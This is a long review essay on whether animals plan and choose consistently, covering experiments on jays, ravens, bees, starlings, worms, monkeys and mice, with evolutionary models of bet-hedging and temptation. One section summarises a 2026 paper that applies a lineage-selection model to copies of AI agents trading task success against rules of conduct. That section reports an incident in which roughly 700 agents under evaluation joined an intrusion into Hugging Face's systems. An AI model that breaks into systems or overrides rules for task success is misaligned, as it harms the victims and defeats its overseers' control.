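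The jays acted against their present appetite, which looks more impressive than a rat pressing a lever less for a food that makes it sick. But jays' ancestors relied on hiding food, so selection could have given them a specialized rule, such as "hide each food where it has been missing". Such a rule would produce the result with the two breakfasts without any prediction of the next morning.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens tasks unrelated to hiding food. They taught five ravens to use a stone to release food from a box, then took the box away. Later, they let the ravens choose one object from a tray holding the stone and several useless objects, and returned the box 15 minutes after the choice. The ravens chose the stone far more often than chance. They also did well when the delay was 17 hours and when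 they had to save a token to trade with a person for food, and they often passed up a small snack to get the useful object.

Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens have a general ability to plan for the future, and that this ability evolved independently in the crow family and in apes. The experiments tested ravens on opening boxes with stones and trading tokens with people. Wild ravens do neither, so a special rule for hiding food can't explain the results.

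Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that the ravens' choices don't require planning either. He simulated both this experiment and an earlier one in which apes saved tools, using a model that learns two kinds of value. One is the value $v(s \to b)$ of doing $b$ on encountering stimulus $s$. The other is the value $w(s)$ of the stimulus itself. If $b$ leads to a new stimulus $s'$, the values change by

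$$\Delta v(s \to b) = \alpha\,[\,u(s') + w(s') - v(s \to b)\,]$$

$$\Delta w(s) = \beta\,[\,u(s') + w(s') - w(s)\,]$$

Here $u(s')$ is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is high for food, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. The more valuable an action has become, the more likely the animal is to choose it.

Suppose the food in the box is worth 10 and the snack on the tray is worth 2. Using the stone at the box leads to food, so being at the box with the stone becomes worth nearly 10. Picking up the stone has led to being at the box with it, so the stone also becomes worth nearly 10. The useless objects stay near zero. When the tray appears, the raven takes the stone instead of the snack because the stone has become attractive in itself. A delay of 17 hours makes no difference, because the raven isn't thinking about the box.

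Lind's model reproduced the main patterns in both studies. He claims only that these experiments can't rule out that ravens and apes learn the way the model does. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the planning account, because the ravens had learned to use the stone and the tokens to get food before the tests began.

Outcome devaluation could help settle whether ravens choose tools for their expected results. Suppose a raven learned to open one box with a stone to get meat and another with a stick to get cheese, then ate its fill of meat shortly before choosing a tool. A raven that expected a particular food from each tool would tend to take the stick. In Lind's model, both tools would keep the values they acquired in training, so the raven's preference would not change until it used the stone again and got meat it didn't want.

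The jays' first night with whole nuts is harder to explain with Lind's model, since hiding food in those rooms had never led to anything, and the ravens' tasks are harder to explain by a specialized instinct. It would be a strange coincidence if the behavior of two related birds had two different simple explanations, but each explanation is plausible for its own experiment, and neither experiment rules out both.

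### Bees that improve and wasps that repeat

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced Fabre's experiment on *Sphex* wasps from his first account in 1879 to the last study Keijzer could find, from 1985. The results had always been mixed, and the wasps did not normally repeat their burrow inspections endlessly. *Sphex* has nonetheless long been the standard example of a mindless insect, and the philosophers and scientists who retold the story usually left out the colony in which Fabre saw less repetition.

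Keijzer's correction removes a bad argument that insects are automatons, but it isn't evidence that wasps plan. A wasp's tendency to inspect the burrow might just weaken each time she does it.

Bumblebees provide better evidence of flexibility. Loukola, Solvi and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, trained bees to roll a small ball to the center of a platform for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee roll the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had fixed the two nearer ones in place. When the bees that had watched were tested, all three balls could move, and these bees usually rolled the nearest one. Many did so even when the nearest ball was black and they had only seen yellow balls rolled.

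The bees in Loukola and colleagues' experiment didn't copy the exact movements they had seen, and evolution probably hadn't prepared them to roll balls to a target. They may have understood that they needed to get a ball to the center. Or they may have learned only to associate balls and the center with sugar, and then started with the first ball they reached. An experimenter could test whether the bees acted because they expected sugar by making sugar unattractive to them, then seeing whether they still rolled the ball when no sugar followed. Loukola and colleagues were studying how bees learn from one another and didn't run this test.

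### Where planning helps prey escape

If planning has evolved in some lineages and not in others, differences in their environments may help explain why. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested when planning helps prey escape a predator by simulating a prey animal that had to cross a grid to a safe place while being hunted. They varied how far the animals could see, how many obstacles there were, and how many possible futures the prey could simulate before choosing a move.

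Light doesn't carry far in water, so fish can usually see only a short way. Planning made little difference to prey that could see only that far, because the predator was already close by the time they saw it. On land, where animals can see much farther, the result depended on the cover. In the open, the predator could see the prey whatever it did, so good plans had little advantage over bad ones. In dense cover, obstacles blocked the view and left few routes to choose from.

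Planning helped most in between, in places like savanna that mix open ground with clumps of cover. There the prey could often see the predator from far away and work out which route would keep a clump between them. A simple rule such as "run away from the predator" might take it into the open even when a longer route behind cover could bring it safely home. Planning helps the robot facing the wall in the same way.

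Mugan and MacIver suggest that moving onto land may have been an important step in the evolution of vertebrate intelligence. Their simulations make this plausible, because planning worked better than reacting for a common problem, escaping a predator. But they gave some of the prey the ability to plan, so they didn't test whether selection could produce it in small steps. Their explanation also covers only one use of planning. A jay that hides nuts for the morning benefits from looking ahead too, and that benefit doesn't depend on seeing a predator.

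### How often has goal-directed control evolved?

The strongest evidence comes only from mammals. Rats, mice and people have all passed devaluation tests, but they could have inherited the ability to act on expected results from a single ancestor, so these results don't show that it evolved more than once.

Corvids, the family that includes jays and ravens, are the best candidates for a separate origin of planning. The lineages leading to birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago, and Kabadayi and Osvath argue that planning evolved independently in each. Even if corvids do plan, showing that their planning evolved separately would require good evidence that the lineages between them and mammals lacked the ability. That evidence is hard to get because an animal can fail a test for many reasons other than being unable to plan. The maze studies in turtles and other animals don't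 settle the question, because an animal can find the right place without planning or currently wanting what is there.

Insects are still more distant relatives, so clear evidence that bumblebees act on expected results would greatly strengthen the case that selection for competence repeatedly produces goal-directed control. No one yet knows how many times goal-directed control evolved, and it could have evolved only once.

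The mammal experiments show that selection can produce goal-directed control that governs only some of an animal's behavior. A mouse that can act on an expected result may stop doing so after a week of steady rewards, and then keep pressing a lever for a drink even when pressing delays the drink.

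## Do animals choose consistently enough to count as maximizers?

Animals often choose consistently among a few familiar options that differ in only one way, and well-practiced monkeys can also make consistent trade-offs between drinks. When options differ in several ways, many species choose differently between two of them if a worse third option is added. Some of this inconsistency is only apparent, but natural selection can also favor choices that fit no fixed ranking, so an animal can have high evolutionary fitness without having one.

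Devaluation tests don't show whether an animal's choices are consistent with one another, so researchers borrow some requirements from economics.

### What consistency requires

*Transitivity*, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, rules out circular preferences like the ones that a money pump exploits.

*Independence from irrelevant alternatives* requires that an animal's preference between A and B stay the same when a third, worse option (a decoy) is added. This condition is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

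Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers have to measure how often they choose each option. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, give the example of an animal that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. When a third option, C, is added, the animal chooses A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The ratio of A to B rises from 3:2 to 7:2, which violates the strict version of independence, because that version requires the ratio to stay the same when an option is added.

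The animal also broke a weaker requirement, *regularity*, because adding an option made it choose an existing one more often. If it had instead chosen A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, it would have satisfied regularity but still broken strict independence.

### Slime molds, worms and other inconsistent choosers

Researchers have seen honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds violate independence, according to Slashdot's *Why Transitivity Violations Can Be Rational*. Hemingway (2021) also lists frogs and fish and notes that biologists still know little about the conditions that produce these violations.

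Even an organism without a brain can choose inconsistently. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered the slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. The slime mold is a single cell with many nuclei that creeps towards food and avoids light. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that it was indifferent between a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in bright light. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational* reports that when starved slime molds had a choice between a good food and a worse one, adding a food they liked even less made them choose the good one much more often.

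Slime molds do better at simpler choices. According to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, they consistently choose the better of two options that differ only in food concentration, temperature or light. Colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants also satisfy independence in some situations, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*.

The clearest example of circular preferences comes from *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports tests in which worms chose between pairs of attractive odors. With one set of three odors, at certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

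A group can produce such a circle even if each member is consistent. Suppose one worm ranks three odors in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two of the three worms prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The researchers ruled out this explanation and traced the worms' irrational behavior to the way odors affect one another's signals inside single sensory neurons.

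Other animals deviate more mildly. Bateson (2002) gave starlings three feeding options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. The birds' choices satisfied transitivity and regularity, but they preferred their favorite to their second choice more strongly when the third option was also available. This violates only the strict version of independence. It suggests that starlings judge options partly by comparison, but the third option widened the difference between the top two, whereas Spurrett's point about relative coding might lead one to expect it to shrink.

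### Monkeys that trade juices

*Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) provides some of the best evidence that animals choose consistently. The researchers had two rhesus monkeys choose between bundles, each containing set amounts of two drinks. They kept one bundle fixed as a reference. In the other, they raised one drink by 0.1 ml and adjusted the second until the monkey chose each bundle half the time, which they took to mean that it was indifferent between them. In one set of choices, a monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for an extra 0.1 ml of grape juice, so it valued grape juice about twice as much.

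Over several months, the researchers measured 921 points of indifference and drew curves through bundles that a monkey valued equally. Curves for better and worse bundles didn't cross, as they would have if the monkeys had valued the same bundle in two incompatible ways. Curves fitted to some of the choices also predicted new points of indifference to within a few hundredths of a milliliter on average.

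The monkeys came close to satisfying transitivity. On average, they violated it in 0% to 13% of trials, depending on the test. When the researchers added a third bundle to a pair, the monkeys still chose their favorite most often.

The results also bear on Thornley's distinction between indifference and a preferential gap. In three-way choices, a monkey with no apparent preference chose each bundle about a third of the time. Adding 0.1 ml of each drink to one bundle raised its share to 52%. If there were a preferential gap between the bundles, such a small improvement shouldn't reliably settle the choice, so the monkeys seem to have been indifferent rather than unable to rank the bundles.

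The monkeys chose with impressive consistency, but only over a narrow range of outcomes. They had months of practice, and every outcome was a drink that came after the same arm movement, so they never had to weigh juice against danger or company.

Monkeys are less consistent when they gamble. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys' choices satisfy continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. But in *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys chose between gambles thousands of times, and their choices often shifted in ways that the independence axiom forbids. The monkeys rarely reversed a preference, but the strength of their preferences changed about as often and as much as it does in people. A model that distorts probabilities explained their choices better than expected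 utility did.

### Mice at the dispensers, capuchins with snacks

Rivalan and colleagues let mice choose freely among four water dispensers in their home cage. In one part of the study, each dispenser gave 22, 19, 14 or 6 microliters per reward, or nothing. In the other, the amount stayed the same but the chance of getting it was 80%, 70%, 50%, 20% or zero. The researchers compared how the mice chose between two good dispensers when the other two gave nothing and when they gave a small reward. In both parts, the mice's choices met the economic requirements for consistency.

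The mice never had to weigh the amount of water against the chance of getting it, though. Rivalan and colleagues say that, with one exception, studies had found violations only when options differed in more than one way. Their own mice also reacted more strongly to differences in chance than to differences in amount that had the same effect on how much water they got. So a mouse choosing between frequent small drops and rare large ones might not pick whichever gave it more water.

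*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi, 2025) tested a different expectation, that more food is better than less. Twelve capuchins chose between one piece of a favorite food and the same piece plus a food they liked less. As a group, they preferred the larger option in every condition. But when they liked the extra food much less than the favorite and had ten seconds between choices, eight of the 12 showed no preference. With 30 seconds between choices, five showed no preference. When they liked the extra food nearly as much as the favorite, only one capuchin showed no preference at ten seconds, and none did at 30.

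Nearly all the capuchins ate the disliked food when they got it alone, so it was worth something to them. But eating it takes time, which may matter more when another chance at their favorite food is coming soon. Being indifferent to an extra snack violates neither transitivity nor independence, but it shows how easily an experimenter can miss something that affects an option's value.

### When hunger looks like inconsistency

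A rational chooser's preferences have to be consistent only while its condition stays the same. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences are circular, but they aren't irrational, because she was hungry when she made the first choice and full when she made the last.

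An animal's condition is harder to keep constant than a person's. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which can change how hungry it is. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that this explained some decoy effects. They gave starlings a choice between an option with more food and one with a shorter wait, and trained them with one of two decoys. One decoy gave a large meal after a long wait, and the other gave a small meal after a short wait. A 60-second interval separated feeding opportunities, so the larger meals affected the birds' total intake more than the shorter waits did. Birds trained with the large-meal decoy were therefore better fed.

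The researchers separated the effect of hunger from the effect of the decoy in three steps:

1. They removed the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate the difference in intake. When the birds had eaten less, they preferred the larger amount more strongly.
2. They brought the decoys back and let intake vary. The same difference appeared in this group of six birds, though it fell just short of statistical significance.
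3. They gave another six birds the decoys but used extra food to equalize intake. They found no difference in the birds' preferences.

Six birds are too few to rule out a small decoy effect. But extra food changed the birds' choices even without a decoy, so hunger better explains most of the change. Similarly, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' monkeys would give up less blackcurrant juice for grape juice after drinking a lot of grape juice.

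A utility function can allow for this by assigning values to combinations of food and hunger, so a hungry starling and a full one can choose differently while maximizing the same function. But an observer who could invent a new internal state for every choice would find any animal consistent, just as a suitable function makes the twitching robot a perfect maximizer. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the birds' intake directly and showing that it affected their choices.

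Hunger doesn't seem to explain the slime molds' behavior, since starved slime molds changed their choices when the third food appeared.

### Starlings that choose the poorer option

Starlings will also give up most of their food for information they can't use. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered them two options, both of which took ten seconds to deliver either food or nothing. One gave food 20% of the time, and a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but the birds had to wait to find out.

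The starlings came to choose the informative option 99.9% of the time, and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it when its chance of giving food fell to 10%. At 5% they still chose it about three quarters of the time, and they abandoned it only when it never gave food.

The birds understood the signals. When they could choose between signals directly, they preferred the one that meant certain food to the one that meant a 50% chance of food, and they preferred the 50% signal to the one that meant no food.

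Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference with a rule that makes sense for a predator. In the wild, a predator can stop chasing prey that it sees is sure to escape. Suppose a chase takes ten seconds, and the predator can immediately tell which 20% of one kind of prey it will catch. In ten encounters, it chases two and catches both, which takes 20 seconds. With another kind of prey, it catches half but can't tell in advance which half. In ten encounters, it catches five but spends 100 seconds chasing. The first kind therefore yields twice as many catches per second of chasing. In the laboratory, the starling can't leave early, so it spends the full ten seconds on every failure.

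In another experiment, the researchers delayed the informative signal until just before the result. As the rule predicts, the birds no longer strongly preferred the poorer option, because a late signal would not save a predator any time.

The rule works less well than it first appears, because it ignores the time needed to find prey. If finding each one takes $s$ seconds, the informative prey is better only when

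$$\frac{0.2}{s + 2} > \frac{0.5}{s + 10}$$

This holds only when $s$ is below about 3.3 seconds. If the chances of a catch were 40% and 50%, the limit would rise to 20 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that starlings ignore search time when they compare two foods, so the rule maximizes food intake only where prey are easy to find or the two kinds are about equally easy to catch.

Whatever its origin, this preference is coherent, even though it leaves the starlings worse off. An observer could describe them as maximizing a utility function that places a high value on early information.

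### A circle of choices that gets the most food

Choices that really are circular can also be the best ones available. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can violate both transitivity and independence while getting food at the highest possible rate. This can happen because one food may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return. The animal has to decide whether to eat what is there now or wait for something better, as BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains.

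A simplified example, with no chance involved, shows how this can produce a circle. Suppose a bird has ten minutes at a feeding site, where it may find two of these foods:

| Food | Value | Time to eat | If the bird eats something else first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 6 | 10 minutes | It stays |
| Beetle | 5 | 5 minutes | It escapes |
| Berries | 7 | 5 minutes | They stay |

Given a choice between a nut and a beetle, the bird should take the nut, because it has time for only one and the nut is worth more. With a beetle and berries, it should take the beetle first and then the berries, for a total of 12. With a nut and berries, it should take the berries, which are worth 7 against the nut's 6. So the bird chooses the nut over the beetle, the beetle over the berries, and the berries over the nut.

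The bird ranks whole visits consistently, by total food, but an experimenter who recorded only the first food it took would conclude that its preferences were intransitive. A trader could not exploit the bird through a cycle of trades by offering it foods one at a time to keep, because it would then rank berries first, the nut second and the beetle third.

The bird can also violate independence. It chooses the nut over the beetle when those are the only foods, but takes the beetle first when it also finds the berries, because the berries will still be there afterwards.

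To test whether an animal's choices are incoherent, experimenters have to know what it expects to happen after it chooses. Even if they make sure that rejected food never comes back, the animal may keep choosing as its ancestors did in places where such food often came back.

### When a whole lineage shares the same risk

In the feeding example, the individual bird still gets as much food as it can. Selection can also favor individuals that don't maximize even their own expected number of offspring, if they all face the same risk at the same time. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model of this in 2011, and *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) restates it for a new purpose.

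Suppose every member of a lineage has to choose A or B. In 70% of generations, everyone who chose A leaves two offspring and everyone who chose B leaves none. In the other 30%, the results are reversed. An individual maximizes its expected number of offspring by choosing A, which gives an average of 1.4. But if every member chooses A, the lineage dies out in the first generation that favors B.

If a share $f$ of the lineage chooses A, the lineage multiplies by $2f$ in a generation that rewards A and by $2(1-f)$ in one that rewards B. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

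$$g(f) = 0.7\,\ln(2f) + 0.3\,\ln\big(2(1-f)\big)$$

This is largest when $0.7/f = 0.3/(1-f)$, which means $f = 0.7$. The lineage grows fastest when the share choosing A matches how often A is rewarded:

| Share choosing A | Individual's average offspring | Lineage's growth rate, $g$ | Change over ten typical generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | Stays the same size |
| 70% | 1.16 | 0.08 | Grows to 2.3 times its size |
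| 90% | 1.32 | −0.07 | Shrinks to about half |
| 100% | 1.40 | −∞ | Dies out |

Individuals that always choose A do better on average, but almost all of their lineages disappear. After 20 generations, only about one lineage in 1,250 would survive, but it would have grown about a million times larger, which keeps the average high.

No utility function that depends only on an individual's own offspring would make the individual strictly prefer a 70–30 mixture to both A and B, because the expected utility of a mixture always lies between the utilities of its parts. An observer can still describe the individual as a maximizer by counting its offspring as a share of the next generation. When 70% of the lineage chooses A, a successful A-chooser has many successful rivals, while a successful B-chooser has few. The two choices then have the same expected share, so the individual is indifferent between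 them. But this makes the value of each choice depend on what everyone else does, and the individual has no reason of its own to choose the right mixture.

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) argues that evolution has a closer connection with theories that relax the independence axiom than with expected utility. Selection can favor a safe food supply over a variable one because extra food brings fewer and fewer extra offspring, which expected utility can represent easily. But selection can also favor safety for reasons that resemble an aversion to risk itself. Okasha's conclusion makes the monkeys' behavior with gambles less surprising, though it doesn't show that shared risk caused it.

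The result depends on individuals sharing the same risk. If A were right for 70% of individuals in every generation, independently, a lineage that always chose A would reliably multiply by 1.4 each generation and outgrow all others. If the risk is partly shared, the best strategy lies between always choosing A and the mixture that is best when the risk is fully shared.

### Copies of an AI agent

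Brennan and colleagues apply the model to AI agents in a draft dated November 2026. Their lineage consists of copies of one agent, and each copy must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. People or automated scorers keep and copy the agents that took the rewarded action, and drop the others. If the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of copies choose the task. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task.

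If developers first select agents in a test environment that rewards only the task, they will favor copies that always choose the task. In the 80–20 environment, such a lineage would last five generations on average before a generation that rewarded conduct eliminated it.

Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn by counting how often each action has been rewarded in each situation. With enough experience, such an agent matches its environment, but later training can undo what it learned. For example, suppose an agent has seen conduct rewarded 90 times and the task ten times. After 20 task-only rounds, about a quarter of its copies would already be choosing the task, and after about 80, it would favor the two equally. With ten times as much early experience, it would need about 800 rounds to favor them equally.

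Brennan and colleagues begin their paper with an incident from summer 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Under their model, selection would have pushed the agents towards putting the task first if only success at the task was rewarded. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behavior. They also tested small neural networks, but don't claim that the results establish how deployed language models work.

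The argument for mixed behavior applies best when one event can remove every copy, as when a company withdraws a model after a scandal. If each customer judges only their own copy, the risks are largely separate, and selection favors whichever action succeeds more often. In the 80–20 example, the best share of copies choosing the task rises to 88% if there is only a 50% chance that all copies in a generation face the same state. Matching what people reward is good behavior only if they reward the right things.

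### Maximizing fitness and having coherent preferences

Biologists and economists use "rational" for different properties. Rivalan and colleagues call behavior biologically rational if it maximizes reproductive fitness, and economically rational if it maximizes expected utility. An animal that always preferred pebbles to leaves and leaves to food could meet every requirement of economic rationality and still starve. In Brennan and Lo's model, an individual helps its lineage grow as fast as possible by choosing at random between two actions, even though one of them usually fails.

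Selection acts on how many descendants an animal leaves in the environments it meets, so inconsistent choices matter only when they affect that number. A starling loses most of its food in the experiment because it can't leave an option that is certain to fail, but its ancestors usually could. Money pumps are also rare in nature, since few animals repeatedly face trades among the same three foods. This is another reason, besides the efficiency Spurrett describes, to expect consistency mainly in trade-offs that animals make often.

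## Why do animals have several competing motives instead of one goal?

Animals have many motives because natural selection favored solutions to many separate problems, such as finding food and escaping predators, and never gave animals the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. It is harder to explain why the motives compete, since an animal could want many things and still weigh them on one scale. Perhaps weighing everything on one scale would take too much time and energy, or animals rely on rules that suit typical environments. Genes in the same body may benefit from different behaviors, or animals may judge some situations better than others. Only some of these explanations have direct evidence. Experiments suggest that brains do compare some very different rewards on a common scale.

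### Old mechanisms in new places

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that animals carry out the adaptations they inherited, whether or not these still help them reproduce. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem for a species' ancestors. Elsewhere they call organisms "adaptation-executers" (quoted in an essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences).

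Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism for avoiding incest, which dampens people's sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in their first few years. Among hunter-gatherers, those people were usually close relatives. On a kibbutz, the mechanism ruled out suitable partners, and knowing that they were unrelated didn't change how people felt.

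Selection leaves such proxies in place partly because it can't act in advance, so a mechanism that fails today can only lead to a different design in later generations. A proxy is also easier to evolve than the knowledge it stands in for. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point out that small mutations can easily make people like carrots slightly more or less. A brain born knowing what vitamin A does would be much harder to evolve. Each proxy relies on its own cues, so an animal that has to eat, mate and avoid predators ends up with many proxies.

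According to Tooby and Cosmides, an animal that can plan still relies on these old mechanisms, because it has to recognize a new situation as one of the kinds its ancestors met. They think emotions help with this by putting the whole animal into a mode that suited such situations. A frightened animal's behavior may therefore be very well coordinated, yet its priorities may be quite different an hour later.

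The kibbutz case is good evidence that human motives respond to old cues and don't aim at fitness. It doesn't explain why motives compete, because an animal could still trade its proxies against one another at fixed rates.

### The time and energy a single scale would take

Suppose an animal has six needs and five ways of meeting each. To choose the best action overall, it would have to evaluate all 30 actions. If it first uses a simple rule to pick its most urgent need, it has to evaluate only five. This shortcut can miss actions that serve two needs at once. For example, a juicy fruit might be the second-best food and the second-best drink, but the best choice for an animal that is both hungry and thirsty.

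Comparing options also takes time, which an animal may not have when a predator strikes. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who argues that evolution removed responses such as freezing from deliberate control because they had worked for so long.

Brains seem to do less work once a behavior becomes routine. Nordli and Todd (2022), in *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality*, describe an experiment in which a tone told rats which arm of a T-shaped maze held chocolate. The researchers recorded from the basal ganglia, deep brain regions that help select actions. At first the cells were active throughout the run. After many trials, activity unrelated to the task fell sharply, and the rest clustered at the start and end of the run. When the tone stopped predicting where the chocolate was, the earlier pattern returned.

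This is only indirect evidence that comparing options on a single scale would take too much work. The rats chose between two arms of a maze, so the experiment doesn't show how much more work it would take to compare chocolate with safety or sleep.

### Rules for typical environments

In 2014, the biologist Tim Fawcett and his colleagues argued that experiments often make animals look irrational because laboratories are much simpler than the environments where the animals' decision rules evolved. In nature, good and bad conditions tend to last for a while, so one poor hour of foraging is a sign that the next may be poor too. An animal that responds to this pattern will make mistakes in an experiment where each reward is independent of the last.

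Experiments with starlings give direct evidence that individual rules misfire in this way. The starlings that gave up most of their food for early information were probably following a rule for abandoning hopeless chases. But this example involves only one rule, so it doesn't show a conflict between motives.

An animal's behavioral rules are likely to conflict when cues that rarely occurred together now do. Suppose a bird finds a full feeder beside a window with a cat behind the glass. In the wild, a cat that close would attack or leave, so selection has had little chance to tune the bird's response to rich food beside a predator that does neither. The bird might keep approaching and retreating, because its rules for feeding and avoiding predators each work well enough alone but selection hasn't adjusted them to each other. This explanation extends Fawcett and colleagues' argument, but evidence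 about one rule at a time can't establish it.

### Genes with different interests

The biologist David Haig looks for the source of inner conflict in the genes. Tooby and Cosmides note that sexual reproduction lets genes in the same body spread by different routes, so no behavior can maximize the fitness of all of them.

Suppose a mother's next child will have a different father. A gene that her present child inherited from her has a 50% chance of being in the next child too. The next child can't inherit genes from the present child's father, so his genes benefit more than hers when the present child takes extra milk and the next child gets less.

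Haig (2006), in *Intragenomic politics*, proposes that genes form two "parties", one favoring greater demands on the mother and the other smaller demands. Genes on the X chromosome may belong to the party that favors smaller demands, because two thirds of X chromosomes come from mothers, compared with half of most other chromosomes. The share is higher for the X because daughters get one from each parent, while sons get theirs only from their mother.

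The most direct evidence that such conflict affects motivation comes from mice. Some mammalian genes are imprinted, meaning that only the copy from one parent is active. According to the review *GNAS locus*, mice without a working maternal copy of the gene *Nesp55* more often took a small immediate reward instead of waiting for a large one. Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018), in *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict*, found that *Grb10*, a gene for which only the father's copy is active, affects the same kind of choice. The two genes influence it in opposite directions, as one would expect if maternal and paternal genes were in conflict.

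It is less clear which trait the genes are in conflict over. Dent, Rienecker and colleagues (2020), in *Mice lacking paternal expression of imprinted Grb10 are risk‐takers*, suggest that it is tolerance of risk. Their mice took more risks than normal mice when they could smell a predator, but were no more willing to explore a new place. Researchers had also linked *Grb10* to social dominance, but *Detailed analysis of paternal knockout Grb10 mice suggests effects on stability* suggests that the gene affects the stability of social behavior instead.

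Even if a mouse's genes conflict, its motives may not compete. Spurrett (2015), in *Intragenomic conflict and Intrapersonal Conflict*, argues that genetic conflict could leave an animal with consistent preferences that don't match the interests of its genes as a group. Imprinted genes also affect body size, as Spurrett notes in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, yet each mouse has only one size. Similarly, genes with opposing effects on patience could produce a single level of patience.

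Spurrett allows that a gene could influence behavior in a way more like a mind-controlling parasite, such as the fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The mouse experiments show that two genes affect a choice, but not that they do so in this way, since removing almost any gene that affects patience would shift the choice in one direction or the other.

### Why a steak on the table is harder to resist

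People find it easy to resist cashews in the pantry but hard to resist them on the coffee table. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that such temptation makes up for people's judgment being less reliable in some situations than in others.

In their model, an animal either accepts an option, such as eating a steak, or rejects it. It has rough estimates of its chance of surviving to reproduce if it accepts, $\hat{p}$, and if it rejects, $\hat{q}$. Selection can't correct these estimates separately for every situation, but it can attach a utility $y$ to eating itself, on a scale where survival is worth 1. The animal eats when

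$$y + \hat{p} > \hat{q}$$

If the animal's estimates were accurate, the best $y$ would be zero, and the animal would eat only to survive. If they are inaccurate, the best $y$ corrects its errors in close decisions, since a slightly stronger taste for steak doesn't change a choice that is already clear.

Suppose, using numbers from one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, that an animal always has a 50% chance of survival if it goes without food. It can only guess at this chance, and its guess is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but it judges its other options accurately. Eating a steak in front of it gives a 37.5% to 75% chance of survival, while hunting for one gives a 12.5% to 100% chance. Both options average about 56%.

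The animal does best with a push of 0.375 towards eating the steak in front of it, but only 0.125 towards hunting. A hunt can be a terrible idea, so the animal should take its doubts about hunting seriously. Eating the steak is never much worse than leaving it, so doubts about eating it are mostly noise.

Selection could produce both pushes by giving the animal a liking for steak worth 0.125 and a penalty of 0.25 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. An animal that resists a steak is then worse off, by its own standards, than if it had never seen one. Samuelson and Swinkels interpret this penalty as temptation.

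The advantage is small. If the two situations are equally common, the penalty raises the average chance of survival to about 58.4%, compared with about 58.1% for the best fixed taste for steak. Even so, animals with the penalty would double in number relative to the others about every 130 generations.

Similar reasoning may explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise seems safe, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two people in 1,000 and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per exposure, but anyone who survives it won't eat another. Someone who crosses the swamp 500 times gets no such warning and has a 39% chance of dying. A fear of snakes that persists after many safe trips is therefore useful.

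The model shows that selection could favor temptation, but Samuelson and Swinkels rely mainly on introspection to show that people feel it as the model predicts. A better test would measure whether temptation is stronger where people's judgment has historically been worse.

The animal in the model also has only one utility function. It feels torn because the function includes both eating and survival, and because the value of refusing depends on what the animal can see. So inner conflict doesn't by itself show that an animal lacks a common scale.

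### Signs of a common scale

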